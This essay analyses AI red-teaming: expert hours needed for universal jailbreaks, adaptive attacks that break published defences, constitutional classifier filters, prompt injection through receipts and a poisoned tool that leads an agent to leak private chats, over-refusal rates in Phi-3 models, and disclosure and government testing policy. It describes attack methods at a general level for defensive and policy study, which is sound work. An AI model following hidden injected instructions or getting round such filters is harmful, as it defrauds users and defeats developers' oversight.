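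These are good results for a method that predicts failures before anyone has seen one. But Jones and colleagues assume that users' prompts come from the same source as the test prompts and that attackers do not adapt to the model. Both assumptions fail when an attacker chooses the input. Their forecasts also depend on ten prompts, so an unlucky sample can shift them a lot. The experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale, while a popular chatbot handles billions of requests a day.

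The researchers suggest building the test set from past conversations or a small trial release. They also propose using the method after release to track how close a model is getting to a failure. This seems to be its most promising use, because the prompts would then come from real users, including some attackers.

### Measuring the effort to break a safeguard

If attackers will search until they find a weakness, testers can measure how long the search takes. OpenAI more or less accepts this measure in the GPT-5.6 system card, which says that universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model and that the company wants them to take considerable time and effort to find.

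AISI has published the best-known figures. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the institute says it found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. It also compares two systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to break the older one with a publicly known method, but more than seven hours to develop a new attack on the other. The results since then come from OpenAI's system cards:

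| Published | Target | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Older system, biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| December 2025 | Newer system, biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, hacking | 6 hours |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6, hacking | Often within hours |

The targets in the table differ, so the results do not show that progress has stalled. Companies have defended biology more heavily than most subjects. For GPT-5.6, AISI's testers could also read the reasoning of the software that monitors conversations, see the exact wording of its policy, and watch its verdicts in real time. This access, which real attackers lack, resembles a leg-up in a bank test.

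A single figure is not enough to describe how well a model resists attacks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, the speaker says the latest models from some companies take about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. Getting a model to comply with requests outside its best-defended subjects can take only ten minutes. A more capable model doesn't necessarily have better safeguards. AISI found that general ability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in how well models resisted attacks.

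The GPT-5.6 tests also show that one group's failure to break a model's safeguards can be a poor guide to whether another group will succeed. OpenAI used the equivalent of 700,000 hours on a powerful graphics chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. Its best attack succeeded on 10 percent of hacking tasks, and on none after the company improved the safeguards. Four private organisations then tested the model for more than a month, and OpenAI dealt with all their findings before the launch. AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every round of its own testing. OpenAI worked to fix those as well, but AISI expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

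Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 went through more than 1,000 hours of outside testing and bug bounties without anyone finding a universal jailbreak, according to Improve the News' *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos AI Model to Public With Safety Guards*. Suppose the testers had the same chance of success in every hour. The rule of three, applied to hours instead of trials, then puts that chance below 3 in 1,000, so a jailbreak would take them more than 330 hours on average. This estimate applies only to those testers and their methods. The same article says AISI made progress towards a jailbreak during its first period of testing. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have succeeded soon after the launch, although Anthropic said it was not a real jailbreak. Anthropic suitably limited its claim about the next version, Fable 5.1, to having "not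 found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak".

A defender can convert the hours an attack takes into money and compare that cost with what the attack would earn. If an expert charges €150 an hour, a seven-hour jailbreak costs about €1,050. The fraud gang that could take €4,500 a day from Lindholt would recover that in less than six hours, so the bank should not rely on the safeguard alone. The success rates companies publish don't allow this comparison. OpenAI reports that its later model GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but it doesn't show how long an attacker would need to find a request among the other 8.5 percent, or whether another safeguard would stop it.

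### What the comparison with safes leaves out

Safe makers have long accepted that every safe can be opened. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing company, rates safes by how long they withstand skilled testers with specified tools. A safe rated TL-30 has resisted hand and power tools for 30 minutes, counting only the time the testers spent working on it. The buyer can then arrange for a guard to check the safe, or for the police to arrive, before a burglar is likely to finish.

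AI safeguards could have similar ratings, but the hours would be less informative. A burglar who has opened one safe must start again on the next, whereas someone who has found a jailbreak can post it online. If 1,000 people use an attack that took seven hours to develop, that is about 25 seconds of work per user. Burglars' tools also improve slowly, but in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A rating in hours of human work could therefore soon be out of date.

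AISI's published times also come from very few attempts. If an expert has the same chance of success in every hour and needs seven hours on average, a second, equally skilled expert would have a 13 percent chance of succeeding within the first hour. If ten such experts worked separately, the chance of at least one succeeding within the first hour would be 76 percent. A popular model attracts far more than ten attackers, so the average time matters much less than the time the fastest one needs.

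A delay is useful only if someone responds before it runs out. AI companies have no exact equivalent of a guard on his rounds, but their monitoring staff can spot repeated attempts, close accounts and block an attack once it starts to spread. A safeguard's rating should therefore include the company's usual response time. It should also state which version the testers attacked, what kinds of request they tried, how skilled they were and what inside information they had. The version can matter a great deal because a company may change its safeguards after a test. OpenAI changed its safeguards several times after AISI's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5, but AISI couldn't check whether the final ones worked because the copy OpenAI supplied had a configuration error.

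## Repairing a model compared with patching software

AISI could not confirm that OpenAI's final repairs to GPT-5.5 worked. With an ordinary software bug, by contrast, programmers can usually find the faulty code, change it and show that the old attack now fails. Developers of a generative model can make a flaw rarer in several ways, but they seldom know its exact cause, and each repair can make the model worse at something else.

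### From a report to a patch

Suppose a bank customer changes a number in the web address of her account statement and sees a stranger's statement. She reports it, and a programmer repeats her steps to confirm the problem. He finds that the website checks whether a visitor has logged in, but not whether the statement belongs to that visitor. He adds a line of code to make the missing check, then searches the rest of the website for the same mistake.

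Next he writes a regression test, a small program that requests a stranger's statement and raises an alarm if it succeeds. The bank runs this test and thousands of older ones whenever anyone changes the website. The new test shows whether the flaw has come back, and the older ones show whether the repair broke anything else, such as a parent's access to a child's account. The bank then installs the new version on its servers, which protects every customer at once.

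Patches can fail too. Log4j is a free component that many products use to keep records. In December 2021 its developers fixed a hole called Log4Shell, which let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. The first fix was incomplete, so the developers released another within days. Companies then had to find every product that contained the component. But the developers knew which feature had caused the hole, and they could switch it off.

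### Why a repaired model is hard to check

The testers' most successful false story got Lindholt's refund agent to pay a €150 refund in 40 of 2,000 attempts. This flaw has no faulty line of code to correct. The model's billions of numbers together make it slightly too likely to pay after such a story, and the same numbers produce its sensible answers to honest customers. The bank and its supplier can change the agent's instructions, train the model further, add a filter or restrict access.

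After any of these repairs, the testers could try the same story on the agent another 2,000 times. If the agent never paid, the rule of three would put that story's success rate below 0.15 percent, with 95 percent confidence. But a fraudster would try a different story, to which that limit would not apply.

Old flaws may also return. By the same rule, testers need about 300 tries without a failure to be reasonably sure that a flaw has not come back at a rate of 1 in 100 or more. Checking 500 old flaws would therefore take 150,000 conversations after every change.

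Repeating old attacks can be very misleading. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. When the researchers, several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. They used programs that propose an attack, score the result and try again, and held a contest with more than 500 people. On a selected set of cases, an automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the contestants together succeeded in every case.

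The study assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power, and some of the programs had access to a filter's score of how suspicious each attempt was. The results therefore show that these defences can fail, but they don't measure how much effort a real attacker would need.

### Changing the instructions

The quickest repair is to add a one-sentence warning about this kind of story to the agent's instructions. The model stays the same, but every conversation now begins with the warning. The agent may then refuse an honest customer with a similar story, or pay the fraudster anyway, because instructions only make some answers more likely than others.

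Nasr and colleagues tested two defences that use extra text to keep a model on the user's task. A standard set of old attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against both. Contestants trying to break the defences found 265 successful attacks on one and 178 on the other. The researchers saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with and without defences like these.

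### Training the model again

Further training changes the model itself. The supplier collects examples that pair the false story with the right response, then adjusts the model's numbers to make that response more likely. Because the model uses the same numbers for everything else, the change can affect answers unrelated to refunds.

*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes how Microsoft repeatedly attacked and repaired Phi-3, a family of small language models. One team trained the models and measured their behaviour, then passed the most promising versions to a separate red team. The red team played ordinary users who asked directly for harmful content and moderately skilled attackers who used known jailbreaks. The first team turned the findings into new training data and started again. After several rounds, the models produced 75 percent less harmful content on average in response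 to the red team's prompts.

That figure mostly shows that known problems had shrunk, because the red team's findings had shaped the training. The models also refused many harmless requests. In a public test with 200 harmful and 250 harmless requests, Microsoft got these results for its own models and for Meta's Llama 3:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
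| Phi-2, an earlier Microsoft model | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3 | 81.5% | 2.4% |

Models that refused more harmful requests generally refused more harmless ones too. But Llama 3 refused slightly more harmful requests than Phi-3-medium and only a fifth as many harmless ones, so a safer model does not have to refuse as many harmless requests as Phi-3-medium did.

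The cycle did not remove every known kind of attack. When Microsoft tested one of its Phi-3.5 models in four languages, an attack spread over several messages still produced violent content and hate speech in all four. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a two-week exercise on the next model that again found several risky behaviours, which Microsoft addressed with more training. Attack texts that a program had generated against Phi-3-medium did not work on Phi-4, but texts generated against Phi-4 itself might have.

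Training a model on more attacks does not necessarily make it harder to attack. Nasr and colleagues broke one training-based defence in 96 percent of attempts, although old attacks had succeeded only 2 percent of the time. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) reports on research in which training on more prompt injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. A red team's large collection of attacks may contain many repeats of the same one.

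### Adding a filter

A filter does not change the model's weights, and a company can replace it without retraining the model. However, filters can block honest users by mistake. Nasr and colleagues attacked four filters. Three failed more than 90 percent of the time, and the fourth failed 71 percent of the time. The researchers still considered filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

Anthropic has published the best evidence that filters can do more than this. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote rules about which information on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons a model may give. They had a language model use the rules to write thousands of examples, and trained one filter on questions and another on answers. The answer filter checks an answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

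Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a single method that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. The 183 who took part spent more than 3,000 hours over two months, and none succeeded. One apparent success depended on an ordinary programming error that let the system briefly keep sending text after the filter had flagged it.

The prototype refused too many harmless questions and was expensive to run. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the same work, reports that an improved version cut the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. It refused 0.38 percentage points more of users' requests and needed 23.7 percent more computing power. Anthropic then gave the public a week to try to make a demonstration version answer eight forbidden questions. The filters held for five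 days, but by the end four of the 339 participants had answers to all eight, and one of them had used a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

This test was easier than a real attack because participants learned immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, and because Anthropic did not change the filters during the week, though it could change them in normal use.

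Further testing showed that attackers could exploit the separation between the two filters, because an answer might look harmless when checked without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two filters with one that checks the question and answer together. This is unusually close to a software patch because it addresses a cause that many attacks shared. Later versions save money by running a cheap check on every conversation and sending only suspicious ones to a more expensive filter. In the newest version, the cheap check reuses numbers the model computes while writing its answer.

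| Version | Attack attempts | Serious jailbreaks found | Users' requests refused | Computing cost, compared with separate filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One combined filter | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Two stages, newest version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

A serious jailbreak here means one that drew reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The newest version clearly saves compute, but the evidence that it is harder to break is weaker than the table suggests. If it were no better than the separate filters, testers would have found three or four serious jailbreaks on average in 198,000 attempts, but they would still have found one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance. The versions also protected different models, and Anthropic changed the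 questions and rewards between some of the tests.

Participants in the bounty also missed a universal jailbreak for the earlier two-stage version that experts outside the programme found with considerable effort and automated tools.

Filters can still hinder an attacker who gets past them, because disguising a conversation can make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two disguises using difficult but harmless science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2 percent correctly without a disguise, 49 percent with one disguise and 32.3 percent with the other.

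### One bypass from report to repair

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the repair of one reported flaw. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and a less restricted related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

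It then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The models returned on 1 July, after the government had lifted the controls. The new filter also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. A patch for Lindholt's website would have closed the hole in every case, probably without inconveniencing anyone.

Users may have gained little in return. Anthropic found that every other model it tried, including some much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. It later published a draft severity scale that gives a jailbreak the lowest rating if it adds nothing to attackers' existing tools. Under that scale, a jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell would have been serious in 2021 but would score zero today, because every security scanner already detects the vulnerability.

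### Restricting access

Suspending a model stops every attack on it but also stops all its useful work, so companies usually choose something milder. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a filter that sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company then rewrote the filter's rules and retrained it, which cut these diversions by about 85 percent. By August, Fable 5 could help with laboratory results or a biology course, but it still did not answer questions on virology, toxicology or molecular design.

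A company can also give trusted people more access. Anthropic exempts some users from its filters after checking their organisation, its compliance with company policy and its information security. This spares legitimate researchers many refusals, but the protection then depends on nobody stealing or misusing their accounts.

### Repairs that do not reach every copy

When Log4j's developers fixed their component, every product that used it could adopt the same patch. AI models share weaknesses but have no common component to patch. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest in which almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models from eight companies. The agents worked in 44 simulated settings, such as shopping and health care. Participants made 1.8 million attempts and got agents to break their rules more than 62,000 times, and every model failed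 repeatedly.

Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, especially if they had succeeded against the most resistant models. The organisers selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. Most of these models broke the rules in nearly every setting within 10 to 100 tries. As in AISI's tests, more capable models were not reliably harder to attack, so a company cannot count on its next model to be free of the last one's weaknesses.

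The problem is worse when a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then copy the model and run it privately, as people can with Phi-3. Sinha and colleagues point out that the developer can no longer repair flaws in those copies. It can publish a better version, but users can keep running the old one and leave out any filter that came with it.

Old versions of software stay in use, as old versions of models do, but the software's owner is usually the person an attacker would harm, so they have a reason to install the patch. A company whose agent is open to prompt injection has the same reason to update. Someone who downloaded a model to get harmful answers has a reason to keep the unrepaired version.

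### Flaws that nobody can patch

Many of the best-known flaws in AI have no known repair. Researchers have spent more than a decade studying images altered to fool image-recognition systems, but have made little progress on making the systems resist them. Prompt injection may be as hard to fix. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, argued in June 2026 that the weakness lies in how language models read text, according to Tech Times' *AI Agent Security Hits Its Reckoning* (2026). Poireault (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that Ariel Fogel of OWASP called it an "unresolved problem" at a security conference that month. If OWASP is right about the cause, "penetrate and patch" cannot succeed even in principle, because each patch stops some attacks but leaves the cause in place.

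Sinha and colleagues reply that computer security also lives with flaws nobody can fully patch. One is Spectre, a family of vulnerabilities in modern processors. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions will come next and starts on them early. It discards the results of wrong guesses, but they leave traces that a hostile program can use to work out secrets such as passwords. Another is the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to announce which internet addresses they can reach. The protocol does not check these announcements. In 2008 a Pakistani telecoms company tried to block YouTube within Pakistan and accidentally diverted much of the site's worldwide traffic.

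In such cases, engineers block the attacks they know about, make new ones harder to carry out and add more layers of defence. Sinha and colleagues recommend the same for AI. This is sensible advice, and Anthropic already follows it. But the comparison with software is less reassuring than it sounds, for several reasons.

Spectre and the routing protocol are harder to exploit than a model's vulnerability to prompt injection. A Spectre attacker has to get a program running on the victim's machine. Someone announcing a false route has to control a network, and other operators can see the route and block it. Someone attempting prompt injection may need only to send an email.

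Engineers also understand these older flaws much better than they understand those in language models. They know why Spectre works and could remove it by building processors that use far less speculative execution, though these would run more slowly. The routing protocol persists mainly because too many networks depend on it. But nobody has shown how to build a language model that can read any document and never follow an instruction hidden in it.

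Most software vulnerabilities have a workable fix, so security teams can give special attention to the few that don't. An AI team may have to give most of its findings that attention. Anthropic notes that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks.

Sinha and colleagues see one advantage for AI in that its developers can still choose safer designs before everyone depends on the current ones, whereas the internet is stuck with its routing protocol. That opportunity is shrinking. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026, all through the same underlying flaw. One target was Claude for Chrome, an agent that works in a web browser.

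### Recording the class and the instance

Sinha and colleagues also propose a change in record-keeping. Security has one public catalogue of general kinds of weakness (CWE) and another of vulnerabilities in specific products (CVE). An AI team could likewise record prompt injection as a class and each working attack as an instance, so July's four attacks would count as four instances of one class.

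At Lindholt, the class might be "the agent follows instructions in customers' documents", and an instance might be a particular receipt that made the agent pay too much. The bank could mark the instance as repaired once the receipt stopped working, but the class would stay open, with someone responsible for limiting the damage. Managers would then be less likely to assume the agent was safe because many instances had been repaired. They could also see from the records when a thousand successful attacks were versions of the same attack.

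It is hard to decide whether two attacks on a model exploit the same vulnerability. Two software bugs usually count as separate vulnerabilities if a programmer could fix one without fixing the other. That rule does not work for a model, because one round of training can affect thousands of attacks, each by a different amount. The contest organisers grouped attacks by similarity of wording, which is practical, but attacks with different wording may exploit the same vulnerability. Even so, rough groups would be better than counting every successful prompt as a new discovery.

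### Designs that limit the damage

If nobody can stop a model from being fooled, engineers can still limit the damage. The simplest method is to restrict the model's permissions. Lindholt has already moved its €150 limit into the refund system. It could also allow refunds only to the card used for the original payment, so that a hijacked agent could not send money to a stranger. A customer who has since cancelled her card would then have to wait for a member of staff.

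Another method separates trusted instructions from untrusted data. This is worth some trouble, because in the agent contest, attacks hidden in material the agent read succeeded in 27.1 percent of sessions, compared with 5.7 percent for attacks typed directly into the chat. Suppose a customer sends Lindholt a receipt to dispute a payment:

1. One model reads the receipt. It has no tools, and can only fill in a form with the date, the amount and the shop's name.
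2. Ordinary software checks that the amount is a number and that all three entries match a payment on the customer's account.
3. A second model, which can request refunds, receives the checked details but never sees the receipt.

An instruction hidden in the receipt might put false details on the form, but it could not reach the model that requests refunds. This works because the form is narrow, which also makes the agent less useful. If the customer sends a letter explaining that the shop promised a replacement and then went bankrupt, the form has no place for that explanation. A free-text box would let the second model consider her case, but it would also let hidden instructions through. The design also does not stop the original false story, because the fraudster tells it directly in the chat.

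The conflict is greater for an assistant that handles invoices. Lindholt could block the assistant from making payments or sending emails once it has read an outside document. A malicious invoice could then do little harm, but the assistant could no longer read an invoice and pay it, which is presumably what the bank wanted it to do.

The bank could instead ask an employee to approve every payment. If one in ten of the refund agent's 40,000 monthly conversations led to a refund, and each approval took two minutes, this would take about 133 hours a month, nearly a full-time job. An employee who has approved hundreds of refunds in a row may also stop reading the requests.

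Approval can fail even when people pay attention. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs in which a malicious tool changed how an agent used another tool that its user had already approved. The agent appeared to send an ordinary message while passing the user's private conversations to an attacker. A hijacked agent could similarly describe a fraudulent payment as a routine refund, so Lindholt's employee should see the amount and the receiving account as the payment system recorded them.

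## Who may test an AI system, who is told and who can compel repair

Lindholt can limit the damage only from flaws it knows about, and an outsider will sometimes find one first. Software companies have spent about thirty years developing customs for what the outsider should do, what the company should do in return and when the flaw may be made public. AI developers have copied some of these customs, but incompletely. They also mostly choose their own testers, although the EU can now demand access to the most capable models. Members of Congress have proposed three bills that would create a US regulator for these models.

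### How people report software flaws

Under coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a weakness first reports it privately to those who can fix it, and makes it public later. A researcher who discovers a flaw in a database program, for example, writes to the company that makes it. The company confirms the flaw, and the two sides agree on a publication date, usually about 90 days away. The flaw gets a number in the CVE catalogue so that the company, its customers and the makers of security scanners can all identify it. The company then releases a patch and the researcher publishes the details. If the company does nothing, the researcher normally publishes anyway when the time is up.

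The disclosure deadline is a compromise. Publishing a flaw immediately lets attackers exploit it before the company can repair it, but a company is under little pressure to repair a flaw that nobody else knows about.

It also matters who learns of a flaw first, because a government that hears early can protect its own networks but can also exploit the flaw in someone else's. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba privately reported Log4Shell to the developers of Log4j, as custom requires. China's industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business because the company had not promptly told the ministry too.

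In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who report vulnerabilities and promises in writing not to sue anyone who keeps to its rules. It lists the systems people may attack, the methods it forbids and roughly what it pays. In 2016 the US Defense Department opened five public websites to about 1,400 registered hackers for just under four weeks. They reported 138 valid vulnerabilities, for which the department paid around $75,000.

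A safe harbour is a promise not to sue. Researchers need one because US law lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation or get around a technical lock on copyrighted work. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, meaning tests that aim to find or fix a flaw and are designed to avoid harm. The policy does not stop companies from suing.

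### Testing against the terms of use

These protections fit AI testers badly. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared the policies of seven developers and found that the terms of service for popular models prohibited users from bypassing safeguards, which red teams have to do. Several companies had bounties and some had safe harbours, but these mostly covered traditional security problems such as unauthorised access to accounts. A researcher who found a way into other people's accounts could therefore have more legal protection than one who got a chatbot to write hate speech.

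Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They give the most detail about Midjourney, which makes an image generator. The artist Reid Southen, who also worked on the safe-harbour paper, tested whether the generator copied existing images, and the company repeatedly suspended his account without warning. The lost subscriptions soon added up to hundreds of dollars, and Midjourney blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open new accounts. In its terms, the company warned users whose copyright infringement cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

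Such risks affect which models people test. According to Longpre and colleagues, outside research concentrated on Meta's Llama models, which people can download and attack on their own computers without risking an account, and on OpenAI's, where enforcement was often lax. Some researchers may also have chosen milder subjects, such as text instead of offensive images. If so, the published research reveals most about the models and harms that were safest to study. This evidence is informal. Longpre and colleagues drew it from conversations among themselves and with their peers, and it leaves out anyone the risks deterred from testing altogether.

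"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that AI companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue anyone who follows its disclosure policy. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also try not to suspend their accounts, and would offer an appeal if it did. In return, researchers would attack only the systems in scope, report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days), and stop if they came across other people's data.

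Criminals could claim to be researchers. The legal promise guards against this because it protects only those who can later show that they followed the rules, and it does not cover crimes. The technical promise is harder to keep because a company has to decide whether to close an account while the attack is still going on, and someone testing the safeguards on biological weapons may type the same messages as someone who wants a weapon.

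Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities and non-profit organisations vouch for researchers. Each organisation would have its own access key and answer for any misuse of it. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers studying Meta's social media data. The paper acknowledges that developers might still approve only a few friendly organisations. An artist like Southen might also have nobody to vouch for him. Advance checks seem reasonable for work on weapons. For work on bias or copied images, where a malicious user gains little, a fair appeal is probably enough.

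A safe harbour also gives researchers little protection if the company alone decides who acted in good faith, as Meta and Anthropic did at the time. A researcher whose findings embarrassed the company would then depend on its goodwill.

OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and to academic safety research after reading a draft of the proposal. A year later, Sinha and colleagues still found that leading companies' policies often left good-faith testers unprotected. By 2026 developers were offering more ways to test their systems, but mostly to people they had selected. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to four private organisations before its launch, and Anthropic exempts approved users from some filters. In 2025 OpenAI began offering bounties of up to $25,000 for jailbreaks of its biological safeguards, but only to applicants it had vetted who had signed a confidentiality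 agreement. Such programmes find flaws, but they are much less useful to someone who wants to publish one.

### When one company's repair protects nobody else

Even a well-handled report may reach only one developer. Language models memorise some of their training text, including personal details. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to behave as an assistant, which mostly kept it from reproducing that text. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) describes an attack that made ChatGPT go back to continuing text, as it had done before its assistant training. A small fraction of the resulting output was copied from its training data. The researchers extracted more than 10,000 memorised passages for about $200 in fees. They told OpenAI on 30 August 2023 and published their paper 90 days later.

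OpenAI blocked the attack, but Google later released models with the same weakness. Several of the researchers worked at Google, so it is more likely that nobody had the job of checking for the weakness than that the company didn't know about it. No rule required a developer to try a published attack on its next model, and no shared record listed which models had passed.

The computer industry handled Spectre, a processor flaw, differently. Google researchers told Intel, AMD and Arm about it in June 2017, because all three designed processors that ran instructions before knowing whether they were needed. The flaw stayed mostly private until January 2018, while the makers of processors, operating systems and cloud services prepared their defences. This took a lot of coordination, but several suppliers could act before attackers read the details.

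Suppose a student discovers that a line hidden in a receipt makes Lindholt's refund agent pay too much. She tells the bank, and it changes how the agent reads receipts. But the weakness may be in the supplier's model, which 40 other banks also use, and rival models may share it. To warn everyone, she would have to find the right address at each company and accept each company's different rules. Longpre and colleagues report that developers' disclosure procedures varied greatly, as did the chance of getting any reply.

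A shared report with one identifier would spare her most of that work. It would need more detail than a software bug report so that other developers could repeat the test. The student would record the model version, the date, the number of attempts and successes, how she judged success, and which rule the agent broke. Each developer could then run the same test and add its own result. The report might show 40 successes in 2,000 attempts on the supplier's model, 12 in 2,000 on a rival's, and no result for a third. The third developer's customers would then have good reason to ask about the missing result.

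Competing companies may worry that such cooperation breaks competition law. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) announces a bill that would let AI companies and others share more information about security threats. One supporter quoted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) expects it to remove antitrust barriers. The bill is mainly about threats to national security, such as foreign rivals copying American models, so it might not help with an agent that misleads customers.

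The US government has also planned a clearinghouse for ordinary software bugs that AI finds. It is meant to confirm the bugs and manage the distribution of patches to hospitals, banks and utilities, according to Hayes, Jolson and colleagues in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. A similar office could receive reports of flaws in AI models, though it would have far fewer patches to distribute.

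### Findings too dangerous to publish

The last step of coordinated disclosure is publication, which may never be safe for some AI findings. The details of a software flaw become much less useful to attackers once most people have installed the patch. If a tester gets a model to explain how to make a virus more infectious, the developer may be able to block the prompt within a week, but the explanation would still be just as dangerous to publish. A jailbreak may also keep working on other companies' models and on downloaded copies that nobody can repair.

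Complete secrecy also has drawbacks. Outsiders could not check whether the developer had fixed anything, and other developers could not test for the same flaw. A company might also call a finding dangerous because it was embarrassing. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who are unsure what they may publish and so share results only with close contacts, which means less well-connected people never hear of the findings.

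Testers can avoid most of this conflict by handling the answer, the method and the result separately. Nobody needs to publish the model's answer about the virus. Testers can share the method privately with other developers and government testers, who need it to check more models. The public can learn that testers bypassed the safeguards, how long they took and whether the repair held. AISI already publishes the hours its experts needed without explaining their techniques. This does reveal that the safeguards can be bypassed, but a determined attacker would assume that anyway, because AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

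*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency urged immediate upgrades to cryptographic standards after disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses, but did not name the algorithms or disclose the methods. In a joint statement, they said they had told the US government first. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid, so the public did not have to rely on the companies' word alone. A finding about biological weapons needs the same kind of confirmation from someone who has seen the evidence and does not work for the developer.

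### Who picks the testers

Lindholt chose and paid its own red team, but the ECB oversaw the test from the scope to the repair plan. AI developers also pay outsiders to test their models, but usually no authority oversees the tests. The developer mostly decides who tests the model, which version they get, what they look for and how much the public learns. Longpre and colleagues point out that auditors have a conflict of interest when the company they audit selects them. They quote a group of civil society organisations that wanted to stop companies being allowed to "assign and mark their own homework".

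*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By the same date, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety and to announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to put minimum standards for those controls in place, and they aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

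The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The order of the deadlines is also odd, because the auditors are due a month before the standards they might check. The companies will write those standards themselves, so an auditor could truthfully confirm that a company had met a very easy standard.

### Government testers without legal powers

Government institutes are more independent of the developers than hired auditors are, but so far they have depended on the developers' cooperation. The UK government's AISI, founded in 2023, tests models under voluntary agreements. For example, AISI could not check the final repairs to GPT-5.5, but the launch went ahead.

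The American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to share models with the department's testers, and Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to reviews before release, according to Techyes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026).

President Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), makes government reviews of AI models more formal. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) explains that several agencies had 60 days to devise a classified process for deciding which models are advanced enough to be covered, and that the National Security Agency makes the final decision. If the developer agrees, the government can examine those models for national security risks for up to a month before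 release, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaims any power to require licences or permits.

A month is short compared with the twelve weeks or more for which testers attack European banks. An earlier version of the order would have had companies share models 14 to 90 days before release, according to Techyes. A month may be enough for testers who concentrate on one model and a few kinds of harm, but it leaves little time to check a repair. Keeping the benchmark classified makes it hard for developers to train a model to score well on it, but also prevents outsiders from telling whether it measures the right things. A European payment company, by contrast, can look up the thresholds that make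 it subject to a test.

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls probably got a repair from Anthropic faster than any bank supervisor could have. But export law has no procedure for deciding which findings require a repair, how good the repair must be or who should check it.

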